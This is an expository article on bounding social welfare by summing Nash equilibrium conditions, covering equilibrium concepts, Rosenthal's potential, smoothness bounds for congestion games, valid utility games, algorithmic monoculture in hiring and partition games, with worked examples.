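# Adding up Nash equilibrium conditions to bound social welfare: how the argument works and where it fails

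## Games, equilibria and the price of anarchy

Game theory studies situations in which several people, firms or programs each make a choice, and the result for each depends on what all of them chose. A Nash equilibrium, the field's best-known concept, is an outcome at which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Equilibria can be wasteful, as when drivers who each take the quickest road open to them end up in a jam that a planner could have avoided. Since the late 1990s, computer scientists and economists have tried to measure this waste. In many of their proofs, they write an inequality for each player stating that the player cannot gain by switching, add these inequalities over all players, and compare the total with the best possible outcome. The resulting bound depends heavily on which outcomes count as equilibria and how one measures waste, so both need exact definitions.

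### Players, profiles and deviations

A game has a finite number k of players. Each player i picks a strategy s_i from a set S_i, and the list s = (s_1, ..., s_k) is called the strategy profile, or outcome. Player i's cost C_i(s) depends on the whole profile, not only on s_i.

An example from Markakis, in *(Network) Congestion Games, Selfish Routing and Potential Games*, is small enough to carry almost every definition. Two drivers want to get from the same start to the same destination. The narrow road takes as many hours as it has drivers, so one hour for a lone driver and two hours each if both use it. The wide road takes two hours no matter what. That gives four profiles:

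| Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Cost to driver 1 | Cost to driver 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| narrow | narrow | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| narrow | wide | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| wide | narrow | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| wide | wide | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A unilateral deviation is a change of strategy by one player while all the others keep theirs. Write s_-i for the strategies of everyone except i, so that (s_i', s_-i) is the profile after player i alone has moved from s_i to s_i'. A profile s is a pure Nash equilibrium if

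C_i(s) ≤ C_i(s_i', s_-i) for every player i and every strategy s_i' in S_i.

Three of the four profiles are Nash equilibria. If the drivers split up, the one on the narrow road needs 1 hour and would need 2 on the wide road, while the one on the wide road needs 2 hours and would still need 2 after switching. If both use the narrow road, each needs 2 hours and would also need 2 on the wide road. Only (wide, wide) is not an equilibrium, because either driver could save an hour by moving to the empty narrow road.

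At (narrow, narrow), either driver could switch to the wide road without lengthening their own trip and save the other driver a full hour, but the equilibrium condition considers only each driver's own travel time. The example depends on the wide road's exact travel time. If the wide road took 1.9 hours, (narrow, narrow) would stop being an equilibrium, and if it took 2.5 hours, (narrow, narrow) would be the only one.

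### Equilibria with chance in them

Some games have no pure Nash equilibrium at all. In rock-paper-scissors, whatever the two players show, at least one of them would rather have shown something else. The usual repair is to let players randomise. In a mixed Nash equilibrium each player i draws its strategy from a probability distribution σ_i, independently of the others, and nobody can lower their expected cost by deviating:

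E[C_i(s)] ≤ E[C_i(s_i', s_-i)] for every i and s_i', with s drawn from the product σ = σ_1 × ... × σ_k.

It is enough to check deviations to single strategies, because the expected cost of a randomised deviation is an average of the costs of the single strategies it mixes. Nash proved in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* that every finite game has at least one mixed equilibrium. In the two-road example, suppose driver 2 always takes the narrow road and driver 1 tosses a coin to choose a road. Driver 1's cost is 2 on either road. Driver 2's expected cost is 1.5, and it would be 2 on the wide road. Neither driver can gain by switching, so this is a mixed equilibrium, with an expected total cost of 3.5.

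Independence is a real restriction, and a correlated equilibrium drops it. Here σ may be any distribution over whole profiles. The standard story has a mediator who draws a profile s from σ, which everyone knows, and privately tells each player only their own part of it. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if following the advice is always at least as good as ignoring it, given what the advice reveals about the others:

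E[C_i(s) | s_i] ≤ E[C_i(s_i', s_-i) | s_i] for every i, every recommended s_i and every s_i'.

*Lectures Notes on Algorithmic Game Theory* (Roughgarden, 2014) uses a traffic light as an example of this. A driver who sees green wants to go, knowing that the cross traffic sees red, and a driver who sees red wants to stop. In the two-road example, a signal at the fork could send one driver down each road, with a coin toss deciding who gets the narrow one. The driver sent to the narrow road has a cost of 1 instead of 2, and the driver sent to the wide road cannot gain by switching because the narrow road is occupied. Separate coin tosses by the two drivers could not produce this pattern, because they would sometimes choose the same road.

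A coarse correlated equilibrium asks for less still. Each player must decide whether to go along with the mediator before hearing any advice, and the only alternative is to commit to one fixed strategy:

E[C_i(s)] ≤ E[C_i(s_i', s_-i)] for every i and s_i', with s drawn from any distribution σ over profiles.

The formula differs from the one for mixed equilibria only in that σ no longer has to be a product distribution. Under the signal at the fork, each driver's average cost is 1.5. A driver who committed to the narrow road would also have an average cost of 1.5, since the other driver is there half the time, and one who committed to the wide road would have a cost of 2.

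Each of these sets contains the one before. A pure equilibrium is a mixed one in which every player puts probability 1 on a single strategy. In a mixed equilibrium, players draw their strategies independently, so a player advised to play s_i learns nothing about what the others will play. s_i must already be a best reply to them, or the player could lower its average cost by moving that probability elsewhere, so every mixed equilibrium is a correlated one. To show that every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated one, fix a deviation s_i' and take the correlated inequality for each possible piece of advice. Averaging these inequalities, weighted by the probability of each piece of advice, gives the coarse inequality.

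In the two-road game, the correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are the same. With only two strategies, committing to one road changes a player's choice only when the advice would have been the other road, so the two conditions are equivalent. Both sets consist of all distributions that never produce (wide, wide). *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) gives an example where the two concepts differ. It has four players and six roads, numbered 0 to 5, and each road takes as many hours as it has users. A mediator tosses a coin to select either the even roads or the odd ones, then spreads the players at random over the three selected roads, two on one road and one on each of the others. Each player's average travel time is 3/2 hours. A player who commits in advance to road 0 has it alone half the time and shares it with one other player on average the other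 half, so the average is still 3/2 hours. But a player who is told to take road 0 learns that all the odd roads are empty, and can switch to road 1 and travel for only 1 hour. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated one.

Finding a mixed Nash equilibrium appears to be computationally intractable even with two players, so it is doubtful that real players reach one. The looser concepts, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, address this concern because they are tractable and simple learning rules lead repeated play towards them.

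### Measuring the waste

The social cost of a profile is the sum of all players' costs, C(s) = C_1(s) + ... + C_k(s). The price of anarchy compares the worst equilibrium with the best profile of any kind, and the price of stability does the same for the best equilibrium:

price of anarchy = (largest C(s) over equilibria s) / (smallest C(s) over all profiles s)

price of stability = (smallest C(s) over equilibria s) / (smallest C(s) over all profiles s)

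For costs, both ratios are at least 1, and a ratio of 1 means no waste. The two-road game has equilibria with totals of 3 and 4 hours and an optimum of 3, so its price of anarchy is 4/3 and its price of stability is 1. Selfish drivers may achieve the optimum or spend a third more time, depending on which equilibrium they reach. If the wide road takes 2.5 hours, the only equilibrium has a total of 4 hours and the optimum is 3.5, so both ratios equal 8/7.

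Each equilibrium concept has its own price of anarchy, and enlarging the set of equilibria can raise it but never lower it. In the original two-road game it stays the same, because every coarse correlated equilibrium is a mixture of the three pure ones, the worst of which has a total of 4. It rises in a variant used in Tardos's *Learning and Games*, where both roads are narrow. In every pure equilibrium of that game, the drivers take different roads, which gives the optimal total of 2. In a mixed equilibrium, each driver chooses a road by tossing a coin, so they choose the same road half the time and the expected total is 3. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 for pure equilibria and 3/2 for mixed ones.

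Many games are more naturally described by payoffs, which players try to maximize. Player i receives Π_i(s), all the equilibrium inequalities reverse, and the social welfare W(s) is the sum of the payoffs. The price of anarchy is then the welfare of the worst equilibrium divided by the maximum welfare, and the price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. Both ratios are at most 1, which is again the ideal.

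Taking the reciprocal of a cost ratio does not give the welfare fraction. Suppose each driver values arriving at 3 and subtracts the travel time. The equilibria do not change, but the worst one has total welfare 2 and the optimum has 3, so the guarantee is 2/3, whereas the reciprocal of the cost ratio is 3/4. If arriving is worth 10, the fraction is 16/17. Adding a constant to everyone's payoff changes the ratio without changing anyone's behaviour, so these fractions are hard to interpret without knowing what counts as zero welfare.

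In *Worst-case Equilibria* (1999), Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced the idea of measuring the worst equilibrium. They asked how much performance the Internet loses because no authority regulates its traffic. Earlier work had mostly compared the optimum with the best equilibrium. They wanted to measure the loss from having no coordination at all, so they compared the optimum with the worst equilibrium and called the result the "coordination ratio". Their social cost was the expected load on the busiest link, rather than the sum of delays. For two identical links, they proved that the ratio is exactly 3/2, and two users who each choose a link by tossing a coin are enough to reach it.

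A worst-case bound is useful because it covers every equilibrium, so nobody has to predict which one will occur. If the price of anarchy in a road network is at most 4/3, central control of the routes would reduce total delay by at most a quarter. But each bound applies to a class of games, and without restrictions on that class there may be no finite bound. *The Price of Anarchy* (Singh and de Raaij, 2026) gives an example with n drivers and two roads, one with a fixed delay of 1 and the other with a delay of (x/n)^p when x drivers use it. It is an equilibrium for all n drivers to take the second road, with a total delay of n. If one driver moves to the first road and p is very large, the others face almost no delay, so the total falls to nearly 1. The price of anarchy therefore approaches n as p grows.

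### Congestion games and Rosenthal's potential

A bound on pure equilibria is vacuous if the game has none. Games like the two-road one always have a pure equilibrium, and the proof is short.

A congestion game has a set E of resources, such as the roads of a network. Each player's strategy is a subset of E, for instance the roads that make up a route, and each player has a list of subsets to choose from. If x_e players use resource e in profile s, each of them pays c_e(x_e) for it, and a player's cost is the sum over the resources it uses:

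C_i(s) = Σ_{e in s_i} c_e(x_e), and therefore C(s) = Σ_e x_e c_e(x_e).

An exact potential function is a single function Φ of the profile that tracks every player's incentives at once. Whenever one player deviates, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's own cost:

Φ(s_i', s_-i) − Φ(s) = C_i(s_i', s_-i) − C_i(s).

Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, showed that every game in this class has a pure equilibrium. The function behind the proof is

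Φ(s) = Σ_e Σ_{j=1..x_e} c_e(j).

Φ can be thought of as the total cost if the users of each resource arrived one at a time and each incurred only the cost at the moment of arrival. The social cost instead counts the final cost c_e(x_e) for every user.

When player i changes strategy, the inner sum for each resource the player leaves loses its last term, c_e(x_e), which was the player's cost there. The sum for each resource the player joins gains the term c_e(x_e + 1), which is the player's new cost there. Resources in both the old and the new strategy keep the same number of users, so their sums do not change. Φ therefore changes by the new costs minus the old ones, which is the change in C_i. There are finitely many profiles, so some profile minimises Φ. No deviation from that profile can lower Φ, so none can lower the deviating player's cost, and the profile is a pure Nash equilibrium.

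The argument does not assume that roads get slower as they fill up, so it also works when sharing a resource lowers its cost to each player. It also shows that players will reach an equilibrium if they switch one at a time, each only when the switch lowers their own cost. Every such switch lowers Φ, so the process must stop, although Markakis notes that the number of steps can be exponential in the number of players.

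On the two roads, Φ equals 1 + 2 = 3 when both drivers take the narrow road, 1 + 2 = 3 when they split, and 2 + 2 = 4 when both take the wide one. A driver who leaves (wide, wide) for the narrow road saves one hour, and Φ drops by one. The three profiles with Φ = 3 are the three pure equilibria. Φ is the same at all three, but the social cost C is 4 at one and 3 at the other two, so the existence proof alone does not give the price of anarchy. Getting bounds from a potential function also requires comparing Φ with C.

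Whether a pure equilibrium exists can also depend on players controlling equal amounts of traffic. Roughgarden (2007), in *Routing Games*, describes a network with four routes in which one player sends one unit of traffic, the other sends two, and some of the roads have quadratic costs. Whatever route one player takes, the other's best reply gives the first a reason to switch, so the best replies cycle and the game has no pure equilibrium. Its price of anarchy is therefore meaningful only for mixed equilibria or looser kinds of equilibrium.

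## The basic argument: one inequality per player, then a sum

Rosenthal's potential function guarantees that a congestion game has a pure equilibrium, but not that the equilibrium is good. Finding the worst equilibrium and computing its cost is rarely practical, so most proofs start from the inequalities that every equilibrium satisfies. These hold for every alternative strategy, so we can choose which alternative to use for each player, usually the player's strategy in an optimal profile s*.

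### The proof in three lines

Let s be a pure Nash equilibrium and s* a profile with the lowest possible social cost. Then

C(s) = Σ_i C_i(s)

≤ Σ_i C_i(s*_i, s_-i)

≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s).

The first line is the definition of social cost. The second applies the equilibrium condition once to each player, with s*_i as the deviation, and adds the k inequalities. The third requires two constants, λ > 0 and μ < 1, for which the inequality holds in the game at hand. Subtracting μ · C(s) from both sides and dividing by 1 − μ gives

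C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s*).

Since s could be any pure equilibrium, the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ).

The first two lines hold in every game, so the difficulty is in the third. The sum in the middle adds k costs from k different profiles, in each of which one player has switched to the optimal strategy while everyone else still plays the equilibrium. These costs can be far higher than any player's cost in s or s*. Suppose two friends each pay 10 a month on an old phone network and would each pay 1 on a new one, but each pays 100 if they are on different networks. Staying on the old network is an equilibrium with a total of 20, and the optimum has a total of 2, but each friend would pay 100 after switching alone, so the sum in the middle is 200. A useful bound therefore requires some feature of the game that keeps a lone deviator's cost in proportion to C(s*) and C(s).

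Roughgarden named this feature in 2009, in the conference version of *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if

Σ_i C_i(s*_i, s_-i) ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s) for every two profiles s and s*.

This is more than the third line needs, because s need not be an equilibrium here and s* need not be optimal. This extra strength lets the same bound cover coarse correlated equilibria and players who are still learning. Roughgarden also notes two ways to relax the conditions. It is enough for the inequality to hold for one optimal s* and all s, and the social cost may be smaller than the sum of the players' costs, since the first line of the proof also works with C(s) ≤ Σ_i C_i(s). Many pairs (λ, μ) usually satisfy the inequality for the same game, and the best bound they give, the infimum of λ/(1 − μ), is the game's "robust price of anarchy".

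The two-road game is small enough to check by hand. Let s* be the optimal profile with driver 1 on the narrow road and driver 2 on the two-hour wide road. For each possible profile s, the table gives the travel time each driver would have if they took their road in s* while the other driver kept to their road in s.

| s (driver 1, driver 2) | Driver 1 takes narrow | Driver 2 takes wide | Sum | C(s) |
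|---|---|---|---|---|
| narrow, narrow | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| narrow, wide | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| wide, narrow | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| wide, wide | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The sum never exceeds 4, which is 4/3 of C(s*) = 3. The other optimal profile gives the same numbers with the drivers swapped, and the sum never exceeds 4 for the two profiles with C(s*) = 4 either. The game is therefore (4/3, 0)-smooth, and the resulting bound of 4/3 equals its price of anarchy.

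### Congestion games with affine costs

Checking every pair of profiles is impractical for a whole class of games, so the third line needs a general argument. Two papers presented at the same conference in 2005 independently gave one for routing games, four years before the pattern had a name. They were *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow* (Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein, 2005) and *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games* (Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, 2005). Both consider congestion games in which each resource has an affine cost, c_e(x) = a_e x + b_e with a_e and b_e nonnegative. For example, a road might have a fixed driving time plus a constant extra delay for every car on it. Both papers prove that the price of anarchy for pure equilibria in these games is exactly 5/2.

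As before, x_e is the number of players on resource e in s. Let x*_e be the number in s*. If player i alone switches to s*_i, what does each resource in s*_i cost? Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, splits these resources into two groups. On those that player i was already using, the load stays at x_e. On the others, player i is an extra user, so the load rises to x_e + 1. Either way it is at most x_e + 1, and

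C_i(s*_i, s_-i) ≤ Σ_{e in s*_i} (a_e(x_e + 1) + b_e).

Now add over all players. Resource e appears once for every player who uses it in s*, which is x*_e times:

Σ_i C_i(s*_i, s_-i) ≤ Σ_e x*_e (a_e(x_e + 1) + b_e).

The individual players have dropped out, and only the loads remain. The right-hand side still contains the product x*_e(x_e + 1), which mixes the two profiles, whereas C(s*) and C(s) contain the squares of x*_e and x_e separately. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias separated them with a fact about whole numbers. For all nonnegative integers y and z,

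y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3) y² + (1/3) z².

Multiplying by 3 and moving everything to one side reduces the inequality to 5y² − 3yz − 3y + z² ≥ 0. If y = 0, the left-hand side is z². If y = 1, it is (z − 1)(z − 2), which is never negative for an integer z, although it is negative at z = 1.5. If y is 2 or more, the left-hand side is smallest at z = 3y/2, where it equals y(11y/4 − 3), which is positive.

The constants come from the two cases where the inequality is tightest. If we replace 5/3 and 1/3 with general λ and μ, the case y = z = 1 requires λ + μ ≥ 2, and the case y = 1, z = 2 requires λ + 4μ ≥ 3. Among the pairs that meet both conditions, λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 give the smallest λ/(1 − μ).

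Applying the inequality to each resource, with y = x*_e and z = x_e, gives

x*_e (a_e(x_e + 1) + b_e) ≤ (5/3)(a_e x*_e + b_e) x*_e + (1/3)(a_e x_e + b_e) x_e.

The terms with b_e satisfy the same bound, because b_e x*_e is at most (5/3) b_e x*_e. Summing over resources makes the right-hand side (5/3) C(s*) + (1/3) C(s). Every affine congestion game is therefore (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, and its price of anarchy is at most (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2. The bound is the same for any number of players and any network.

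A network with three junctions, u, v and w, attains it. A one-way road runs in each direction between every two junctions. The two roads into u have zero cost, and each of the other four has a cost per user equal to its number of users. Each of the four players can take the direct road or detour through the third junction.

| Player | Direct route | Detour | Cost if all take detours | Cost after switching alone |
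|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u→v | u→w→v | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| 2 | u→w | u→v→w | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| 3 | v→w | v→u→w | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |
| 4 | w→v | w→u→v | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |

If everyone goes directly, each player has a road to themselves and the total is 4. If everyone takes the detour, the total is 10, and no player can gain by switching alone. The ratio is 5/2. Roughgarden calls this the AAE example, after Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein. It reaches 5/2 because every step of the proof holds with equality. When everyone takes the detour, each player is indifferent between the two routes. No player's direct route shares a road with their detour, and each road with a cost has one user in the optimum and one or two in the equilibrium, which are the cases where the integer inequality is an equality. Everyone going directly is also an equilibrium, as Scarsini points out in *Games on Networks*, so the price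 of stability here is 1.

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias found a different example that works for any number of players from three up. In its bad equilibrium, each player uses three resources, two of which are each shared with one other player, and has cost 5. In the optimum, each player uses two resources alone and has cost 2. With two players, the worst possible ratio is 2.

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias also showed that a different choice of deviations can improve the bound. If all k players have the same strategies available, player i can consider switching to any player's strategy in s*, not only s*_i. This gives k inequalities per player, which they averaged before summing. Some of these strategies contain resources that player i already uses, where switching would not raise the load by one. The basic proof ignores this because s*_i may contain no such resources, but the average always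 includes some of the reduction. The bound becomes (5k − 2)/(2k + 1), which is 8/5 for two players and approaches 5/2 as k grows, and they gave examples that attain it. The two-road game belongs to this class, and its ratio of 4/3 is well below 8/5.

Awerbuch and colleagues extended the argument in another direction, to players who control different amounts of traffic. They multiplied each player's inequality by that player's traffic before adding, so that the left-hand side again became the total delay. Loads are then no longer whole numbers, and the integer inequality does not apply. They used the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality instead, which bounds a sum of products by the square root of a product of sums, and obtained

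C(s) ≤ √(C(s) · C(s*)) + C(s*).

Dividing by C(s*) gives r² ≤ r + 1, where r = √(C(s)/C(s*)). So r is at most the golden ratio, about 1.618, and the price of anarchy is at most its square, about 2.618. This bound is exact too. It also fits the λ and μ pattern, because √(C(s) · C(s*)) ≤ μ · C(s) + C(s*)/(4μ) for any positive μ, and the best choice, μ = (√5 − 1)/4, gives the same 2.618. Letting players differ in size raises the worst case only from 2.5 to 2.618.

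### Payoffs and diminishing returns

A payoff game is (λ, μ)-smooth if

Σ_i Π_i(s*_i, s_-i) ≥ λ · W(s*) − μ · W(s) for every two profiles s and s*.

At an equilibrium s, the welfare W(s) is at least the sum on the left, so W(s) ≥ λ · W(s*) − μ · W(s), and therefore

W(s) ≥ λ/(1 + μ) · W(s*).

The denominator is now 1 + μ, so a large μ weakens the guarantee but does not eliminate it, whereas for costs the argument gives no bound once μ reaches 1.

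The best-known payoff example is older than the routing results. Vetta (2002) studied what are now called valid utility games in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies*. In a typical case, firms choose where to open shops from a set E of possible locations. Each firm's strategy is a subset of E, and U(s) is the set of locations that have a shop in profile s. The social welfare is W(s) = V(U(s)), where V assigns a nonnegative value to every set of locations.

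V is submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns: a new location adds at least as much value to a small set as to any larger set containing that small set. We also assume that V is nondecreasing, so adding a location never lowers it. Each firm's payoff must be at least its marginal contribution, the amount by which W would fall if the firm closed all its shops. The payoffs must also satisfy W(s) ≥ Σ_i Π_i(s). The proof doesn't need equality, so welfare can also include benefits to customers.

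Again the task is to bound the mixed sum. Suppose firm i alone switches to s*_i. Its payoff is at least what its new shops add to the shops of its rivals:

Π_i(s*_i, s_-i) ≥ V(U(s*_i, s_-i)) − V(U(∅, s_-i)),

where ∅ means that firm i has no shops. These k quantities all start from different sets, so they do not add up to anything recognisable. Submodularity makes it possible to replace them with smaller quantities that do. Start with Z_0 = U(s), all the shops of the equilibrium, and add the optimal shops of one firm at a time, so that Z_i = Z_{i−1} ∪ s*_i. The set Z_{i−1} contains all the shops of firm i's rivals in s, and possibly more. By diminishing returns, s*_i adds no more to Z_{i−1} than it adds to the rivals' shops alone, and so

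Π_i(s*_i, s_-i) ≥ V(Z_i) − V(Z_{i−1}).

When these inequalities are added, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the ends survive:

Σ_i Π_i(s*_i, s_-i) ≥ V(Z_k) − V(Z_0) ≥ W(s*) − W(s).

The last step holds because Z_k includes every location in U(s*) and V is nondecreasing. The game is therefore (1, 1)-smooth, and every pure equilibrium has at least half the maximum welfare. The order of the firms makes no difference.

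With just two firms and two towns, welfare at equilibrium can be as low as 1/2 of the optimum. Serving either town is worth 1. Firm 1 can open in either town, while firm 2 can open only in the first, and if both open there, firm 1 gets all the customers. In that case firm 1 earns 1 and would earn the same in the second town, so it has no reason to move, and total welfare is 1. If firm 1 moved, both towns would have a shop and welfare would be 2.

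The guarantee improves when returns diminish less sharply. *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups* (Liu, Chong and Pezeshki, 2016) cites Vetta's more precise bound of 1/(1 + c), where c is the curvature of V. Curvature compares what an element adds when everything else is already present with what it adds on its own. It is 0 if the amount each element adds never depends on the others, and 1 if some element adds nothing once all the others are present. Two firms' shops in the same town count as separate elements here, so c is 1 in the two-town example. In the summation argument, μ falls from 1 to c. If adding elements can lower V, Vetta's guarantee of 1/2 holds only up to an additive term that depends on V, because the last step of the proof fails when adding the equilibrium shops to the optimal ones might reduce the total value.

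### Firms that hire from the same ranking

The (1, 1) pattern also appears in a recent model of hiring. When many employers use the same algorithm to rank applicants, they share its mistakes, which is called algorithmic monoculture. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that two firms may both do best by using an accurate shared algorithm, even though they would hire better people overall if each used its own, less accurate evaluator. They did not establish how large the loss can be. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that every equilibrium has at least half the optimal welfare, for any number of firms and sources of advice.

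In this model, n firms each want to hire one person from a common pool. Each candidate is worth the same to every firm, but nobody knows the values in advance. A firm's strategy is the source it chooses to rank the candidates. Firms that choose the same shared source receive the same ranking, and rankings from different sources are independent. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. A firm's payoff is the expected value of the person it hires, so social welfare is the expected total value of everyone hired.

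To see why the sum works, we compare an equilibrium s with an optimal profile s* for a fixed order of the firms. The candidate whom firm i hires in s* is "snatched" if an earlier firm hires that person in s before firm i's turn, and "available" otherwise. Together, the two groups are worth W(s*). A firm hires every snatched candidate in s, and no one counts twice, so the snatched candidates are worth at most W(s) in total. The available candidates are therefore worth at least W(s*) − W(s).

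Now let firm i alone switch to its source in s*. If its candidate from s* is still available, the firm hires either that person or someone whom its new ranking places higher. If the second case is no worse on average, the firm's payoff is at least the value of its available candidate. Adding over firms gives

Σ_i Π_i(s*_i, s_-i) ≥ W(s*) − W(s),

which is the same inequality as in valid utility games.

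A candidate higher on a firm's list can be worse on average than one lower down. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example in which firm i chooses last. In s, its rivals use odd sources that lead them to hire everyone except the best candidate and the two worst. In s*, the rivals leave the top three. If firm i's candidate from s* is still available in s, that candidate must be the best one. But a ranking with any noise in it will sometimes put one of the two worst on top, so switching to the highest-ranked available candidate makes the firm worse off on average.

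To rule this out, they require every source to be stochastically consistent. This means that for any two candidates and any two positions in the ranking, with everyone else's position fixed, the ranking is at least as likely to put the better candidate in the higher position as in the lower one. This mild condition holds if the source estimates each candidate's value with independent errors from the same normal distribution. It also holds in the standard Mallows model, where a ranking is less likely the more pairs it has in the wrong order.

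The following example shows that the factor of 1/2 cannot be improved in general. One candidate is worth 1, another is worth slightly less, and a huge number are worth nothing. Source A always puts the best candidate first and orders the rest at random. Source B puts both valuable candidates in random positions among the top n. If all n firms use B, they hire the top n and get both valuable candidates. If they all use A, they almost certainly get only the best one, but no firm gains by changing to B alone. The loss arises because A always identifies the best candidate, whom each firm hopes to be first to hire, but is useless to firms that choose later. Both sources are shared, so a lack of independent opinions does not explain the loss.

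Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that monoculture is "not that bad". That is fair as a claim about the worst case, since the guarantee does not shrink as the number of firms grows. Still, losing half of the achievable value would be a lot, and the optimum used for comparison is only the best that firms could do with the available sources. Welfare in the model also counts only the firms' gains, so the result does not address the unfairness of one algorithm rejecting the same applicant everywhere.

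Without consistency, equilibrium does not guarantee any constant fraction of the optimum. In another of the paper's examples, the shared algorithm ranks an excellent candidate first and worthless ones directly below, while the private evaluators find a range of decent candidates. Using the algorithm is each firm's best choice whatever the others do. With ten firms, the equilibrium has a total value of 10 and the optimum almost 55, and the ratio between them grows in proportion to the number of firms. For partial consistency, suppose the right order of two candidates is at least 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one. The guaranteed fraction is then (1 − δ)²/(1 + (1 − δ)²), which is about 45% for δ = 0.1 and 20% for δ = 0.5.

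## Partition games: players who choose a group

In the proofs so far, a player's deviation was usually its own strategy in the optimal profile. That choice can work badly in a partition game, where each player chooses a group and its payoff depends on who else is in it. Feldman and Friedler give two examples in *A Unified Framework for Strong Price of Anarchy in Clustering Games*. When mobile phone providers discount calls between their own customers, people want the same provider as the friends they call most. Radio stations want a frequency that no nearby station uses, to avoid interference.

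Both cases fit one model. The players are the nodes of a network, and the edge between players i and j has a weight w_ij ≥ 0 that measures how much they matter to each other. If players want to match, like the phone users, i and j each receive w_ij when they are in the same group and nothing otherwise. If players want to differ, like the radio stations, i and j each receive w_ij when they are in different groups and nothing otherwise. Player i can receive at most d_i, the total weight of player i's edges, so the optimal welfare W(s*) is at most Σ_i d_i.

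### Two groups

Suppose there are two groups, both open to everyone, and the players want to differ. This is the max-cut game, in which an edge between the two groups counts as "cut" and each player wants as much of its edge weight cut as possible. A player who switches groups exchanges its cut edges for its uncut ones. If it has Π_i(s) cut now, it would have d_i − Π_i(s) after switching, so at an equilibrium

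Π_i(s) ≥ d_i − Π_i(s), and therefore Π_i(s) ≥ d_i/2.

Adding over players gives W(s) ≥ (1/2) Σ_i d_i ≥ (1/2) W(s*). The same steps work for players who want to match, because switching also swaps the edges that add to a player's payoff for those that don't.

Four players around a square table show that 1/2 is exact under both rules. Each has an edge of weight 1 to the player on either side. Two adjacent players are in group A and the other two are in group B, so everyone has one neighbour in their own group and one in the other. Everyone receives 1 and would still receive 1 after switching, so this is an equilibrium, with a total of 4. The total would be 8 if players who want to differ alternated between A and B, or if players who want to match all joined A.

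Every player in this equilibrium is indifferent to switching. *Structured Coordination Games on Planar Graphs* (McAlister, 2026) uses it as an example of an equilibrium that is not strict. If one player switches without losing anything, another can then gain by switching, and those two moves lead to the optimum under either rule. But the bound does not depend on exact ties. If the players want to match and the edge inside each pair has weight 1.02 instead of 1, every player would lose by switching, and the equilibrium still has only 50.5% of the optimal welfare.

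The proof compares W(s) with the optimum but never uses s* to choose a deviation. Using s*_i would have given a worse bound, even with two players who are joined by an edge of weight 1 and want to be in different groups. Let s* put player 1 in A and player 2 in B, and let s be the reverse. Both profiles have welfare 2. But a player who switches alone to its group in s* joins the other player and receives nothing, so Σ_i Π_i(s*_i, s_-i) = 0, and smoothness requires μ ≥ λ. If s instead puts both players in A, then W(s) = 0 and the sum is 1, so λ can be at most 1/2. Under these two constraints, λ/(1 + μ) is at most 1/3, although every pure equilibrium of this game is optimal. The bound is worse because s*_i depends on the names of the groups, which do not affect the players' payoffs.

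### More groups and a random deviation

With k groups, let m_i(c) be the weight of player i's edges to players in group c. These k numbers add up to d_i. In group c, player i receives m_i(c) if it wants to match and d_i − m_i(c) if it wants to differ. For example, a player might have ten neighbours in three groups, each with an edge of weight 1:

| Group | Neighbours in it | Payoff there if the player wants to differ | Payoff there if the player wants to match |
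|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3.33 |

At an equilibrium, the player's payoff is at least as high as in any of the k groups, so it is at least the average over them. However the neighbours are distributed, this average is the same:

Π_i(s) ≥ ((k − 1)/k) · d_i for players who want to differ,

Π_i(s) ≥ (1/k) · d_i for players who want to match.

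Adding the equilibrium conditions over all players guarantees (k − 1)/k of the optimal welfare in the first case and 1/k in the second. Kliemann, Shirazi Sheykhdarabadi and Srivastav (*Price of Anarchy for Graph Coloring Games with Concave Payoff*, 2015) credit the first bound to Martin Hoefer's 2007 doctoral thesis and prove the second in the same way.

The average is a player's expected payoff after moving to a group chosen at random. We can also think of this random move as a repaired version of s*_i. Renaming the groups does not change the welfare of s*, and if we rename them at random, player i's optimal group is equally likely to be any of the k. Feldman and Friedler likewise combine the inequalities for all renamed versions of the optimum instead of relying on one. The repair matters most for players who want to match. Suppose s* puts two friends together in A, while s puts one in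 B and the other in C. Each would find A empty after moving there alone, so with three or more groups the fixed deviation s*_i forces λ = 0 and gives no bound.

A larger version of the square table shows that both averages are exact for every k. Suppose there are two teams of k players, with an edge of weight 1 between every two players from different teams, and each of the k groups contains one player from each team. Every player has one neighbour in each group, so it receives k − 1 if it wants to differ and 1 if it wants to match, whichever group it joins. This makes the arrangement an equilibrium in both games. In the optimum, everyone receives k, either because each team has its own group (if players want to differ) or because all players are in the same group (if they want to match). With ten groups, the equilibrium has 90% of the optimal welfare when players want to differ and 10% when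 they want to match.

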